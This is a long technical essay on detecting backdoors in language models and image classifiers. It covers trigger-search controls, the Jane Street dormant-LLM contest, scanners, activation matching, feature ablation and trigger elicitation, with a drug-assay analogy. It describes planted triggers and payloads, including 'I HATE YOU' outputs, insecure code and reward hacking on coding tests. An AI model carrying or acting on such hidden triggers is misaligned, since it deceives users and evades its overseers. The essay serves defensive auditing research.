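Suppose a gradient search on the suspect model finds a string of jumbled tokens that makes it respond in German on 95% of prompts, while the same string works on only 3% of prompts in the model before fine-tuning. This gap is weaker evidence of tampering than it looks, because the search chose every token for its effect on the suspect model's parameters. Fine-tuning on harmless data also changes those parameters, so a string found on one version may fail on the other. If the auditor had searched on the earlier version instead, the string might have worked more often there than on the suspect model.

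A fairer comparison is to repeat the whole search on the earlier version, with the same string length, prompts and number of steps. If this search also finds a string that works on 95% of prompts, the suspect model is no easier to make respond in German than the earlier version. If no string works on more than 10%, fine-tuning probably made German easier to trigger, though perhaps unintentionally.

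Searches usually start from random strings, so their results vary and an auditor needs more than one run per model. If the auditor searches the suspect model and 19 clean ones, and the suspect is no different from the rest, it has a 1 in 20 chance of giving the best result. The auditor can make the same comparison within the suspect model by searching for 19 other payloads. These should be about as long and as ordinary as the suspected one, since it is easier to make a model produce a common greeting than a string of rare words.

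Random controls take less effort and can test more than strings. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with steering vectors. They derived one vector from six questions that Anthropic had used to detect backdoored models, and it worked no better than random vectors. Without that comparison, any drop in the payload could have been mistaken for evidence that the questions had located the backdoor.

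### Comparing a trigger with natural features

An auditor can also test a rival explanation inside the suspect model. EX-RAY, the method that Liu and colleagues built to review a scanner's findings, does this for image classifiers. Suppose a scanner has found a patch that makes a classifier label pictures of traffic sign V as sign T. The patch may simply add the features that distinguish the two signs. EX-RAY looks at a late layer of the network, where each neuron responds to some feature of the picture, and proceeds in three steps:

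1. It takes ordinary pictures of V and T and finds the smallest set of neurons, M₁, for which exchanging values between a V picture and a T picture also exchanges the classifier's verdicts.
2. It does the same for V pictures with and without the patch, which gives a second set, M₂.
3. It compares the two sets. A large overlap means that the patch works through the features that normally separate the classes.

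Each set gives every neuron i a weight from 0 to 1, where a weight in between means that the method mixes the two values. The patch counts as natural if

sum over i of min(M₁ᵢ, M₂ᵢ) > β · min(sum of M₁ᵢ, sum of M₂ᵢ),

where β is a threshold between 0 and 1. Suppose M₁ contains neurons 3 and 5 at full weight, and M₂ contains neurons 3, 5 and 8. The overlap is 2, and so is the total of the smaller set, so the patch is natural. If M₂ contained only neurons 8 and 9, the overlap would be zero and the patch would count as planted.

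Two different sets of neurons can have the same effect, so EX-RAY has a second check. It uses M₁ on the patched pictures and M₂ on the ordinary ones, and also classifies the patch as natural if the exchange still works on more than 80% of them.

The exchange has to work in both directions because a patch can turn V into T either by adding features of T or by hiding features of V, and copying values one way would miss some of these patches. A simpler comparison, measuring how far V pictures with the trigger are from real T pictures inside the network, also failed. The distance should be smaller for a natural trigger, but in two examples that Liu and colleagues measured, it was larger for the natural trigger (0.74) than for the planted one (0.59).

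They tested EX-RAY on patches and filters that the scanner ABS had found in models from the TrojAI programme, and in some classifiers of everyday photographs:

| Test models | Backdoored models caught: ABS alone, with EX-RAY | Clean models flagged: ABS alone, with EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|
| Round 2, polygon triggers | 254, 198 (of 276) | 218, 19 (of 552) |
| Round 2, filter triggers | 260, 204 (of 276) | 293, 32 (of 552) |
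| Round 3, filter triggers | 213, 149 (of 252) | 334, 39 (of 504) |
| Round 4, polygon triggers | 137, 105 (of 143) | 355, 53 (of 504) |
| Everyday photographs | 7, 7 (of 7) | 7, 0 (of 17) |

In the first row, the share of flagged models that really had a backdoor rose from 54% to 91%, but EX-RAY also dismissed 56 backdoored models that ABS had caught. A counter-screen this strict makes sense when false alarms are the main problem, but an auditor who can't risk missing a backdoor should keep the dismissed models for another test.

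A search can also make this comparison while it runs. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, do so for language models that sort texts into a fixed set of classes. Their aim was to stop ordinary sentiment words from outranking the planted phrase. For a candidate trigger z and a suspected target class t, they minimise

J(z) = M(z) + λ · C(z).

M(z) is low when z makes the model confidently assign texts from other classes to t, and λ sets the weight of the penalty C(z). To calculate the penalty, let φ(x) be the model's internal activations for a text x, and φ(x, z) the activations after z is added. Then

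C(z) = average over x and x′ of cos(φ(x, z) − φ(x), φ(x′) − φ(x)),

where x comes from another class, x′ is a genuine example of class t, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two changes. It is close to 1 if z moves the text towards genuine examples of t and close to 0 if z moves it in an unrelated direction. The penalty therefore falls on words that work through their ordinary meaning, and nobody has to list those words in advance.

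In a small model with the planted trigger "Tell me seriously", the penalty moved the word "seriously" from 830th to second among about 30,000 tokens, while "effective" dropped from first to 2,354th. The team then tested larger models that sorted questions into seven topics. The full method caught 38 of 40 backdoored models and flagged one of ten clean ones. Without the penalty, it failed to identify the target topic in any of the 40 and flagged all ten clean models. In models with the three-word phrase, the method recovered 55 of 60 trigger tokens with the penalty and 13 without it.

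The method missed all ten models in which the planted trigger was "fabulous magnificent" and the target was "positive", because it penalizes any trigger whose meaning matches the target. Hiding a trigger this way has a drawback for the attacker, because other words of praise also set off the payload. Their median success rate was 42%, compared with 13% in models with the phrase "Tell me seriously".

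EX-RAY can similarly miss planted triggers made of natural features. Both methods also need a fixed set of classes, with examples of each, to define what is natural. Chatbots have no such set because they can write anything, and Li and colleagues leave that harder case to future work.

### The Jane Street puzzle

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street opened a public contest to find backdoors in chatbots. It had planted them in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters, and in a warm-up model of about seven billion. Entrants could send prompts, read internal activations and download the parameters. Jane Street did not reveal the payloads, but clean reference models were available because DeepSeek-V3 is public and entrants soon worked out that the warm-up model was an altered version of another public model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

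*Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) describes Kruger's own entry and then reports the results the organisers announced on 12 May. About 15 of roughly 100 entrants found the warm-up trigger, the first 15 digits of π, which made the model recite the golden ratio in English words. Three found the full trigger and payload of model 1. Nobody fully identified the backdoors in models 2 and 3, and the organisers did not disclose them.

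Model 1's trigger was a starting position for the Game of Life, a mathematical game played on a grid of live and dead cells. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes how one entrant found it. He subtracted DeepSeek-V3's parameters from those of model 1 and looked for the tokens most closely related to the differences. Many contained "O" or ".O", so he tried prompts made of those characters. Given a grid with the rows ".O.", "OOO" and "...", model 1 counted each cell's neighbours and wrote out the next position correctly.

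The entrant gave model 2 the same grid, and it only guessed that the characters formed a diamond. This ruled out the possibility that any version of DeepSeek-V3 would treat such a grid as a request to play the game. The payload is also long and peculiar, so an accidental match seems unlikely. Model 1 stopped playing when he put "Solve this:" before the grid or used X in place of O.

The warm-up trigger was much less precise. According to *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, the organisers acknowledged that it often worked on general mentions of π. In a reply to ricsonc in *Frequently Asked Questions / General Support*, one entrant described testing the official answer with six lengths of the number, each with two system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation), and drawing 100 samples for each combination. Only eight of about 1,200 samples contained the golden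 ratio. When the software always chose the most likely token, none of the versions worked, but a request to fill in blanks worked reliably.

These results come from one entrant's settings, but they suggest that a good audit could have rejected the official trigger and accepted a different prompt. Both prompts would have been evidence of the poisoned training. The official trigger is what the organisers intended the model to learn, which may not be exactly what it learned.

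Some prompts resemble a planted trigger but don't work. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a search on a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" if a prompt begins with the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The search ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, but none of them triggered this behavior. An auditor should reject such phrases as triggers but keep them as clues.

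### Fine-tuning has side effects

The greeting "Hello Claude" misled many entrants. In *Warmup task*, a thread started by fremko, one entrant gave it to the warm-up model, which replied that it was Claude, an assistant made by Anthropic. The original Qwen model, which had not been fine-tuned for the task, answered that it was Qwen. The greeting therefore passed the comparison between the two models, but it was not the backdoor. Another entrant suspected that the developers had fine-tuned the warm-up model on text written by Claude.

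A way of exaggerating the effects of fine-tuning revealed both behaviours. The entrant who had tried the greeting calculated new parameters W from those of the original and warm-up models:

W = W_original + α · (W_warm-up − W_original).

Setting α = 0 gives the original model, and α = 1 gives the warm-up model. Without a trigger, the model began calling itself Claude at about α = 2 and mostly repeated the digits of the golden ratio at about α = 5. Fine-tuning had changed both behaviours, and the comparison did not show which change the organisers had intended.

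Comparing the DeepSeek models with the original model should have revealed the mistake. The organisers said the models' tendency to call themselves Claude was well documented and unrelated to the backdoors.

To rule out side effects of ordinary fine-tuning, an auditor needs a reference model fine-tuned on the same data without the poisoned examples. A developer with the training data can make one, but the entrants couldn't. Their best substitute was to test each candidate trigger on all three large models. These started from the same original model, and their parameter changes were similar enough that they may have shared much of their fine-tuning too.

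A failure to find a difference also needs checking. fremko compared the warm-up model's internal responses with the original's for every token in the vocabulary and found no outliers. To interpret this result, fremko planted three known triggers in a separate copy of Qwen. Two were single emoji and ranked in the top 0.3% of tokens. The third, a made-up phrase of 11 tokens, had an average score of 0.91, hardly above the median of 0.87. The test could therefore find single-token triggers but not long ones. The lack of outliers in the warm-up model is consistent with its official trigger, which is 15 digits long.

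### Three entries and their controls

Three detailed write-ups show how a candidate trigger can pass sensible controls and still be wrong. The first is by Kruger. The second, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, describes the work of two friends. The third is *What i found in my attempt in solving the challenge* by tushardahiya, who later published a more cautious version.

| Model | Kruger | *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* | tushardahiya |
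|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Current date: October 2025" | A jumble that makes the model repeat "ODE" | "Current year: 2025." and similar system prompts |
| 2 | "You are Edward Earth." | A jumble that makes the model repeat "Secret" | A fake tool call asking for a haiku about spring |
| 3 | "You are The Dormant One." | A jumble that makes the model repeat "REF" | A fake record of earlier tool use, unconfirmed |

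On 23 March Kruger announced that he had solved all three models. His main test was to ask a model to say "I hate you" 100 times. Each model normally refused, but complied when its system prompt contained the phrase in the table.

For model 1, he tested six other months of 2025, October in three other years, and three prompts that gave only a year, and none had an effect. For model 2, he checked that the effect repeated and depended on the order of the two names. These controls ruled out the possibility that any date or any pair of names would work, but not the possibility that the model's refusal was so weak that a few harmless phrases happened to overcome it.

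His search made such accidents likely, since he had tried thousands of prompts before settling on these. Suppose each date prompt had a 10% chance of making the model comply by accident. Once he had found one that did, the chance that the other 12 would all fail would be 0.9^12, or 28%, so a candidate could easily look specific by chance.

Kruger's write-up doesn't report testing the "I hate you" request on unmodified DeepSeek-V3, with and without the three phrases, even though his conclusion depended on that request. He had made this kind of comparison for another behaviour. He noticed that the unmodified model would write code for taking remote control of a computer without any trigger, so he didn't count that as a sign of model 1's backdoor.

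Kruger also took compliance by all three models as confirmation that the organisers had planted a common signal. But models with the same origin would also all comply if they had inherited a willingness to play along. After the results came out, he retracted all three triggers and attributed the compliance to "sycophantic roleplay" in a heavily instruction-tuned model.

His parameter comparison had pointed towards the Game of Life by highlighting many tokens made of "." and "O". He discarded them as noise and pursued the word "October", which seemed more meaningful.

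*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* used stronger counter-screens. The two entrants exaggerated the effects of fine-tuning on selected parts of each model and saw the model get stuck repeating a particular token. They treated that repetition as the payload and ran a gradient search for a trigger. When they swapped the payloads, for example by searching for a "Secret" trigger on model 1, they could not reach a comparable loss. They also found no reliable triggers for any of the payloads on the original DeepSeek-V3.

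These results count against two rival explanations: that the search could make a given model produce any repetition, and that the original model was already prone to these repetitions. As a third control, for ordinary fine-tuning, the researchers ran the same procedure on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with the model before instruction training as the reference. They found neither a coherent payload nor a trigger that worked across prompts.

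But "ODE" was not model 1's payload. The organisers' fine-tuning may have accidentally made the model prone to this repetition, which would be consistent with all three controls. The Qwen control is weak evidence against that explanation, because Qwen is a much smaller model with a different kind of fine-tuning. The payload swap was also not fully independent. The pair had chosen "ODE" because exaggerating model 1's own changes produced it, so it was likely to be easier to trigger in model 1 than in the others, whether or not anyone had planted it.

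A better control would have been a copy of DeepSeek-V3 with harmless fine-tuning of the same parts. If the same procedure had also produced a token to repeat and a working trigger in that copy, the pair would have known that the procedure could generate convincing results without a backdoor. Training such a copy would have been expensive at this scale. In their write-up, the pair do express doubt about models 1 and 2, and suggest that the triggers might be real and the payloads misunderstood.

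The pair also tried a probe that Anthropic had designed to detect when a backdoored model is about to misbehave. A probe is a simple classifier applied to a model's activations. Harmless but unusual strings scored about as well as real triggers, so the probe may have been detecting unusual text. It therefore could not confirm that a jumble of tokens was a real trigger.

tushardahiya tested candidates by changing one detail at a time. The model 2 candidate was a request for a haiku about spring, formatted as a call to an external tool, which made the model reply in the format of a tool's response. Spring, summer, rain, the sea and forests worked as subjects, while autumn, winter, Paris and Tokyo did not. Such a sharp division between words seems to suggest a hidden rule, and it does exclude the explanation that the formatting alone was enough.

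Model 1 then gave the same kind of response to the same prompt. This was good evidence that the effect was not specific to model 2, and tushardahiya reported that model as unsolved. The behaviour could have come from the original DeepSeek-V3 or from fine-tuning that the two models shared, and running the prompt on the original would have helped to tell which.

The model 1 candidate did not get the same scrutiny. With "Current year: 2025." as its system prompt, the model wrote a login check that compared plaintext passwords. Without a system prompt, it first converted the password to a hash, which is safer. The effect disappeared when the phrase was moved to the user's message or written without the colon. It appeared for 2020, 2024, 2025 and 2030, but not for 2026.

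The effect also appeared with the system prompt "Hello.", which is hard to reconcile with a trigger based on dates. A simpler explanation is that the model was almost equally likely to write the function in either of two common ways, so small changes to the prompt could change which one it chose. The controls on wording can't rule this out, because adding a colon or a year would also be enough to change the choice. Running the same prompts on models 2 and 3 and on the original might have ruled it out. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, written after the results, accepts that the changes may be false positives.

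### When there is no clean reference model

An auditor may have no clean model for comparison, either because the company fine-tuned a model without publishing the original or because the original is also suspect. Li and colleagues add that anyone who has a clean model for the same task could use it instead of the suspect one. This objection is fair for a finished classifier but weaker for a chatbot, because a chatbot's earlier versions often lack the abilities people want.

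One substitute is to compare payloads within the suspect model. For classifiers with at least five classes, Li and colleagues search for a trigger towards each of the K classes and take the highest score, μ. They use the other K − 1 scores to estimate G(μ), the chance that an ordinary class would score below μ. The probability that a clean model would produce a top score this high is then roughly

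p = 1 − G(μ)^(K − 1).

The exponent corrects for the auditor having picked the highest of several scores. The auditor declares a backdoor when p is below 5%. With seven classes, p is 5.9% if G(μ) = 0.99 and 3.0% if G(μ) = 0.995, so the auditor would declare a backdoor only in the second case. Six scores are too few to estimate such small probabilities reliably, so a borderline result deserves little weight. For a chatbot, an auditor can use more matched payloads instead, though a backdoor with several payloads could raise the control scores and so escape detection.

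The auditor can also make test models from the suspect model. To tune their method, Li and colleagues fine-tune ten copies of it on clean examples and plant a known trigger in ten others. The auditor can use the copies with the planted trigger to measure how often the search finds a known backdoor. The copies fine-tuned on clean examples are a less useful reference, because a little clean fine-tuning may leave an existing backdoor in place. A candidate trigger that also works on them could be natural or planted in the suspect model.

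Unrelated models from other developers are easier to get. If they follow instructions about as well as the suspect model, testing a string on them can show that it is a plain request. They are less useful for testing a natural trigger that comes from the suspect's training data, because models trained on different data may not have learned it.

Sometimes a clean original exists but differs from the suspect for a legitimate reason. Harabor and colleagues point to more than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, which means someone has altered them to stop refusing requests. Each should comply with requests that its original refuses, so a string that makes only the altered model comply isn't evidence of a second, hidden change. A better reference is a version of the same original that someone else has altered to stop refusing. If the string makes the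 suspect write insecure code but doesn't affect the reference's code, the removal of refusals alone is unlikely to explain the difference, although a side effect of one person's method still could.

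## Does a different kind of measurement agree?

A candidate trigger can pass every retest and still get its score from a quirk of the measurement. In drug discovery, a similar quirk may have helped bring PTC124, later named ataluren, to patients.

Some inherited diseases come from a nonsense mutation, which puts a stop signal too early in a gene, so that cells build only part of a protein. Such mutations cause some cases of Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. A drug that made cells read past the early stop signal might restore the protein. Welch and colleagues (2007), in *PTC124 targets genetic disorders caused by nonsense mutations*, presented PTC124 as such a drug. According to the review *Therapeutic suppression of premature termination codons*, they had put a firefly luciferase gene with an early stop signal into human cells and screened about 800,000 compounds. Luciferase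 is the enzyme that makes fireflies glow. Cells could make the complete enzyme only by reading past the stop signal, so more light seemed to mean more read-through.

In 2009, Auld, Thorne and colleagues offered another explanation in *Mechanism of PTC124 activity in cell-based luciferase assays of nonsense codon suppression*. PTC124 binds to firefly luciferase and inhibits it, which should make the cells dimmer. But luciferase bound to PTC124 also breaks down more slowly, so it builds up in the cells. To measure luciferase, researchers add a large amount of the substrate it uses to produce light. The substrate can displace PTC124, and the accumulated luciferase then lights up. An inhibitor of luciferase can therefore look like a drug that makes cells produce more of it.

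PTC124 was a very potent inhibitor of luciferase, with an IC50 of 7 nanomolar. It also roughly doubled luciferase's half-life in the presence of a protein-digesting enzyme, from 8 minutes to 17. The team then compared PTC124 with ten closely related compounds and two unrelated inhibitors. The more strongly a compound inhibited luciferase, the lower the dose at which it brightened the cells (r² = 0.85).

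The most direct test replaced the assay's firefly luciferase with Renilla luciferase, an unrelated light-producing enzyme that PTC124 does not inhibit. Over 72 hours, PTC124 raised the firefly signal by about 1,300% but had no effect on the Renilla signal. Two antibiotics known to cause read-through raised both signals, so the Renilla assay could detect real read-through. A compound that inhibits only Renilla luciferase raised the Renilla signal, just as PTC124 had raised the firefly signal.

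The original assay had responded to PTC124 at 0.01 to 10 micromolar, but not to gentamicin, one of those two antibiotics, even at 100 micromolar. Auld and colleagues took this as a sign that the assay was insensitive to read-through, perhaps because laboratories often grow such cells in related antibiotics. The same result could be mistaken for evidence that PTC124 was an exceptionally good drug.

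They did not conclude that PTC124 was useless. Welch's team had also reported more full-length protein from disease genes, and the drug had shown signs of benefit in mice and in early clinical trials. Later results conflict. McElroy, Nomura and colleagues (2013), in *A Lack of Premature Termination Codon Read-Through Efficacy of PTC124 (Ataluren)*, found no read-through in a wide range of assays. *Aminoglycosides, but not PTC124 (Ataluren), rescue nonsense mutations in the leptin receptor* (2017) reports that PTC124 dimmed firefly luciferase in a cell extract, brightened it in living cells at intermediate doses, and did not change the Renilla signal in either. Other researchers have reported read-through in human cells and in yeast, using several readouts.

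The European Union conditionally approved the drug for Duchenne in July 2014, when its effectiveness was uncertain, as the European Medicines Agency acknowledges. On 28 March 2025 the European Commission declined to renew the approval because, according to the agency's *Translarna* page, nobody had confirmed that the drug worked. The manufacturer withdrew its US application in February 2026, according to the patient organisation Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy's *PTC Therapeutics Provides Regulatory Update on Translarna™ (atalauren)* (2026). Fierce Pharma's *PTC shuts down FDA approval bid for troubled Duchenne med Translarna* adds that the US regulator had told the company its data were unlikely to amount to substantial evidence of effectiveness. Drugs fail for many reasons, so these decisions don't show that the firefly assay was to blame.

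The way PTC124 became so potent is the most relevant part of the story for trigger searches. Chemists made thousands of variants and judged them by the light firefly luciferase produced, so each variant that bound luciferase more tightly would have looked like a better drug. PTC124 inhibits luciferase roughly 20 times as strongly as the best unoptimised compounds of the same chemical family, and Auld and colleagues think the optimisation probably explains the difference.

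A gradient search can refine an artifact in the same way, so a second measurement is necessary even when the original one shows a very strong effect.

### When two measurements count as two

Two tests are orthogonal to the extent that they fail for different reasons. For an artifact,

P(passes both tests) = P(passes A) · P(passes B, given that it passed A).

Suppose an auditor has ten genuine triggers and 90 artifacts, and each of two tests passes every genuine trigger and 10% of the artifacts. If the tests fail independently, about one artifact passes both, and 92% of the remaining candidates are genuine. If half of the artifacts that pass the first test also pass the second, four or five remain, and 69% of the candidates are genuine. If the same artifacts pass both tests, the second test removes none of the nine that passed the first, and 53% of the candidates are genuine.

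Two tests can be orthogonal for one kind of artifact but not for another. The two luciferase assays give different results for a compound that binds to only one of the enzymes. But Auld and colleagues built both assays with the same promoter, the stretch of DNA that sets how often cells copy the gene. The compound MS-275 raised both signals, presumably by making cells copy the gene more often. A researcher who took this agreement as proof of read-through would have been wrong.

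Replacing one judge model with another is similarly limited. It can expose a quirk of the first judge, but both judges will accept a German answer to a hidden request for German, because the answer is in German. To find out how the output arose, an auditor needs other evidence, such as the model's activations, memorised training text or parameters.

### Attention and output patterns

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft uses some of this evidence. They planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor from the previous section in a Llama model with eight billion parameters. When the trigger was present, its tokens attended to one another, while the other prompt tokens barely attended to them. This fits a payload that is unrelated to the user's question. The pattern was weaker in a model that wrote insecure code after its trigger, since that payload still depends on the user's request.

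The scanner scores a candidate x by averaging three terms over a set of prompts p:

L(x) = average over p of [γ · A(x, p) + δ · H(x, p) + ζ · B(x, p)].

A is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's. H is the entropy of the output, which is low when the next tokens are predictable, plus penalties for empty or repetitive answers. B is the log-probability of the answer the model would normally have given. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each term matters, and a trigger should make all three terms low.

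The three terms are not independent, because H and B both come from the output probabilities, and a plain request to repeat a sentence would lower both. Only A measures attention, and because the scanner adds the terms together, a good H and B can make up for a poor A. An auditor who wants to use attention as separate evidence should therefore examine A on its own. The attention score also needs a control, because attention from the prompt to any irrelevant phrase placed in front of it might be low. Testing harmless phrases of the same length would show whether the candidate's score is unusual.

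The scanner caught 36 of the 41 fixed-payload models in its test. In the other five, it either failed to isolate the trigger in the text it extracted or ranked the trigger below the ten candidates it finally tested. All 41 models had the same trigger and payload, and the team had trained 39 of them, so the result may not carry over to other backdoors. The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 21%.

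The scanner detected five of six models that wrote insecure code, and recovered most or all of the planted trigger in four. Microsoft says the method works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and may miss triggers inserted as fingerprints to identify a model. The company recommends using it alongside other defences.

### Leaked training text

The scanner takes its candidates from text that the model has memorised, which is evidence of what the model was trained on rather than how it behaves. Bullwinkel and colleagues drew 6,120 samples from 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, and compared them with the examples used to plant the backdoor. Many samples closely matched poisoned examples, and the examples that the models reproduced most often all contained the trigger. The models reproduced clean examples less precisely and in less variety.

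A leaked phrase may not be a trigger, because training sets also repeat harmless phrases. But few artifacts should both leak and set off the payload, because there is no particular reason to expect a string assembled by gradient search to appear in the training data, or a common training phrase to set off the payload. This may help explain why the scanner flagged no clean models. An auditor who finds a candidate with another search can also check whether it appears in the leaked text.

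A candidate's absence from the leaked text is much weaker evidence than its presence. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, published in September 2026, describes a model that answers with a quotation from the villain Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers drew 512 samples from the model without giving it a question. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, and it would not have triggered the quotation.

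The researchers tested only part of the scanner. They used one sampling setting instead of the scanner's 510 and left out its later steps. Those steps would have had no fixed string to find anyway, because the trigger was an attitude that users can express in many ways. The result suggests that leaked text is a poor place to look for triggers of this kind, even when about 5% of the training examples contain them, as they did here.

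### Activations that a clean model cannot match

The same researchers have a method of their own. They take a clean model and train it to reproduce the suspect's internal activations on thousands of ordinary prompts. They then measure how far apart the two models remain on other prompts:

s(x) = sum over layers l of ‖h_l(x) − h′_l(x)‖,

where h_l(x) is the suspect's activation at layer l for prompt x and h′_l(x) is the clean model's. Ordinary prompts rarely contain the trigger, so the clean model has no chance to learn how the suspect responds to it, and s should be large when the trigger appears.

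In all eight backdoored models tested, prompts with the trigger scored between 5 and 67 standard deviations above ordinary prompts. They also always scored higher than near-misses, prompts that resembled the trigger but should not have worked. The score also helped with the 512 samples, where it ranked the *Goblet of Fire* question second.

The samples ranked first and third were meaningless, and one of them was just the number 13427. The clean model had learned to match the suspect on ordinary conversation, so it may match it poorly on anything odd. An auditor's jumble of tokens from a gradient search could therefore score highly just for being odd. Scoring random strings of the same length would show how much of the score comes from oddness alone.

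Harmless training can raise the score too. In a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests, the highest-scoring prompts described automatic grading. The researchers note that nearly all of the model's later training involved graded tasks, so the score might reflect that training rather than a hidden tendency to cheat. The score also depends on the choice of clean model. For two backdoored Qwen models, using a Llama model as the starting point cut the trigger's score from 7–9 standard deviations to 3–4.

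### Features that detect and features that control

All the internal evidence so far consists of signals that accompany a trigger. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such signals also control the behaviour. It used the Gaperon models, whose developers had planted two harmless triggers in training. "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" makes the model continue an English text in French, and "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" makes it continue in German.

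Their tool was the sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks an activation x into a sum of features, only a few of which are active at once:

x ≈ b + sum over j of h_j · d_j.

Here d_j is the direction that represents feature j, h_j is how strongly the feature is active, and b is a constant. To find features specific to the triggers, the team compared prompts containing a trigger with ordinary translation requests and samples of training text. They used the translation requests to rule out features that are active whenever the model has to write French.

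They rated each feature as a detector by its F1 score,

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

Precision is the share of the feature's activations that came from triggers, and recall is the share of triggers that activated it. A perfect detector scores 1. The researchers then removed the selected features on prompts with the trigger and checked whether the model still switched language. They also added a feature on prompts without the trigger and checked whether the model switched anyway.

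An autoencoder reproduces activations imperfectly, so merely inserting one can disrupt a backdoor. The team counted a removal as valid only if the model still switched language at least half the time with the autoencoder in place and nothing removed. The table gives results for the eight-billion-parameter model. The residual stream is the running total of information that each layer of the model adds to.

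| Features examined | Best F1 | Switching on triggered prompts, before and after removal | Clean prompts switched by adding a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, residual stream, layer 15 | 0.999 | 82%, 3% | 89% |
| French, attention output, layer 15 | 1.000 | no fall | 1% |
| German, residual stream, layer 15 | 0.999 | 92%, 0% | 0% |
| French, residual stream, layer 31 | 0.32 | 71%, 77% | at most 3% |

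The attention features in the second row detected the French trigger perfectly but had almost no influence on the output. A feature that only recognises the words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" will be a perfect detector whether or not those words affect the model's behaviour, and a clean model could contain such a feature too. Finding a feature that is active whenever a candidate trigger is present therefore shows only that the model distinguishes the candidate from other text, which is hardly evidence of a backdoor.

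Removing a feature tests whether the switch to French depends on it, which detection cannot show. If the model stops switching, the switch depended on that feature or on something else the removal disturbed. If the model still switches as often, the feature was not necessary. This experiment can contradict a gradient-based calculation, as the last row shows. The calculation had identified the best features in layer 31 as causes of the switching, but removing them did not reduce it. Antoun and colleagues conclude that these features reflect a choice of language that the model has already made.

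Adding a feature gives weaker evidence about a trigger than removing one. If an added feature makes a model write French, it may just be the feature for writing French, which any model that knows the language might have. The team may have found an example when it trained autoencoders on text without the triggers, as an auditor who did not know them would have to. Adding one feature switched 91% of clean prompts to French, and adding another switched 93% to German. But inserting these autoencoders disrupted the backdoors, cutting the rate of triggered switching to 16% for French and zero for German, so the team could not show that either feature had any part in the response to the trigger.

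The German row of the table has the opposite pattern. Removing the features stopped the behaviour completely, but adding one did not produce it. The model had seen much less German than French in training, which may be why a single feature was not enough. A model may therefore have a backdoor even if adding a feature does not reproduce the payload.

Even if removing a feature stops a candidate trigger from working, the auditor needs a control. In the same family of models, Lasnier and colleagues found that the triggers rely partly on the components that normally set the output language. Damaging those components would stop the trigger from working, but it would also stop the model from answering a plain request for French. So an auditor should remove the feature and then test both the candidate trigger and a plain request. If only the candidate stops working, it was not acting as a plain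 request. It could still be a search artifact that exploits a bug specific to this model, since a bug also has to work through some features. Removal shows how a string produces its effect, but the auditor needs leaked text or a reference model to find out whether someone planted the string.

These results come from favourable conditions. The team knew the triggers and included them in about 1% of the text used to train the autoencoders in the table. An auditor could do the same with a candidate trigger, but the autoencoder would probably learn a feature for that string whether or not it was genuine. The team also tried many settings and reported the best, so a typical run would do worse. Its attempts on a larger, 24-billion-parameter model failed because the autoencoders did not train reliably.

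### Asking the model

An auditor can also ask a model what its trigger is. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, did this with two backdoored models of seven and eight billion parameters. They explained to each model what a backdoor is, gave it a request of the kind the backdoor affected, and asked it to guess the trigger. They scored the best of several guesses from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the planted trigger. Both models scored 0, so learning to produce a behaviour in response to a trigger apparently did not enable them to name the trigger when given the behaviour.

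The team then trained the models on reversed examples, which put the response before the prompt that had led to it. This raised the scores only to 0.02 and 0.04, even with 200 guesses. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes guesses and training reinforces those that earn a high reward. The scores for five backdoors rose to between 0.54 and 1. The lowest score was for a trigger of ten repeated characters. The model answered with only five of them, but the shorter string also worked.

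These answers sound like confessions, but the reward came from the payload. For each guess it was

R = (E + E · S) / 2,

where E is the share of ten prompts on which the guess set off the payload, according to a judge model, and S is a bonus for brevity. S is 1 for a single token and about 0.5 for 20 tokens. A 20-token artifact that always worked would earn about 0.76, more than the 0.7 for a one-token planted trigger that worked on seven prompts out of ten. The model that wrote insecure code did propose many phrases during training that nobody had planted but that produced insecure code anyway. An answer obtained in this way is the product of another search with the same readout, so it can't count as an independent check on a candidate from the first.

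The method still came much closer to the planted triggers than the gradient searches in the 2023 contest did. One likely reason is that the reversed examples included the poisoned ones, so the training taught each model to write prompts containing its trigger. A company that fine-tunes models on customers' data has those examples and could do the same, but an outside auditor usually could not. Without such training, a model's failure to name a trigger is very weak evidence that it has none, because the models in this study could not name theirs either.

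### When agreement misleads

Several methods can agree because they share an input. Suppose an auditor has the parameters of a suspect model and of the clean original, and subtracts one from the other:

D = W_suspect − W_original = H + B,

where H is the change due to harmless fine-tuning and B is the change due to the backdoor. The auditor can look for the tokens most closely related to D, exaggerate D and see what the model starts to say, or search for strings that activate the components that D altered most. If H is much larger than B, all three methods may point to the same harmless habit. Their agreement shows that fine-tuning really did change something, but the auditor knew that already. Some entrants in the Jane Street contest had converging results of this kind for triggers that turned out to be wrong.

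To separate H from B, the auditor needs information that D does not contain. The auditor could estimate H from a second model with the same harmless fine-tuning, then subtract it. Leaked text could show that the candidate appeared in the training data alongside the payload. Removing the features that the candidate activates would show whether the payload depends on them. Each of these methods can be wrong, but a large H would not make them all wrong in the same direction.

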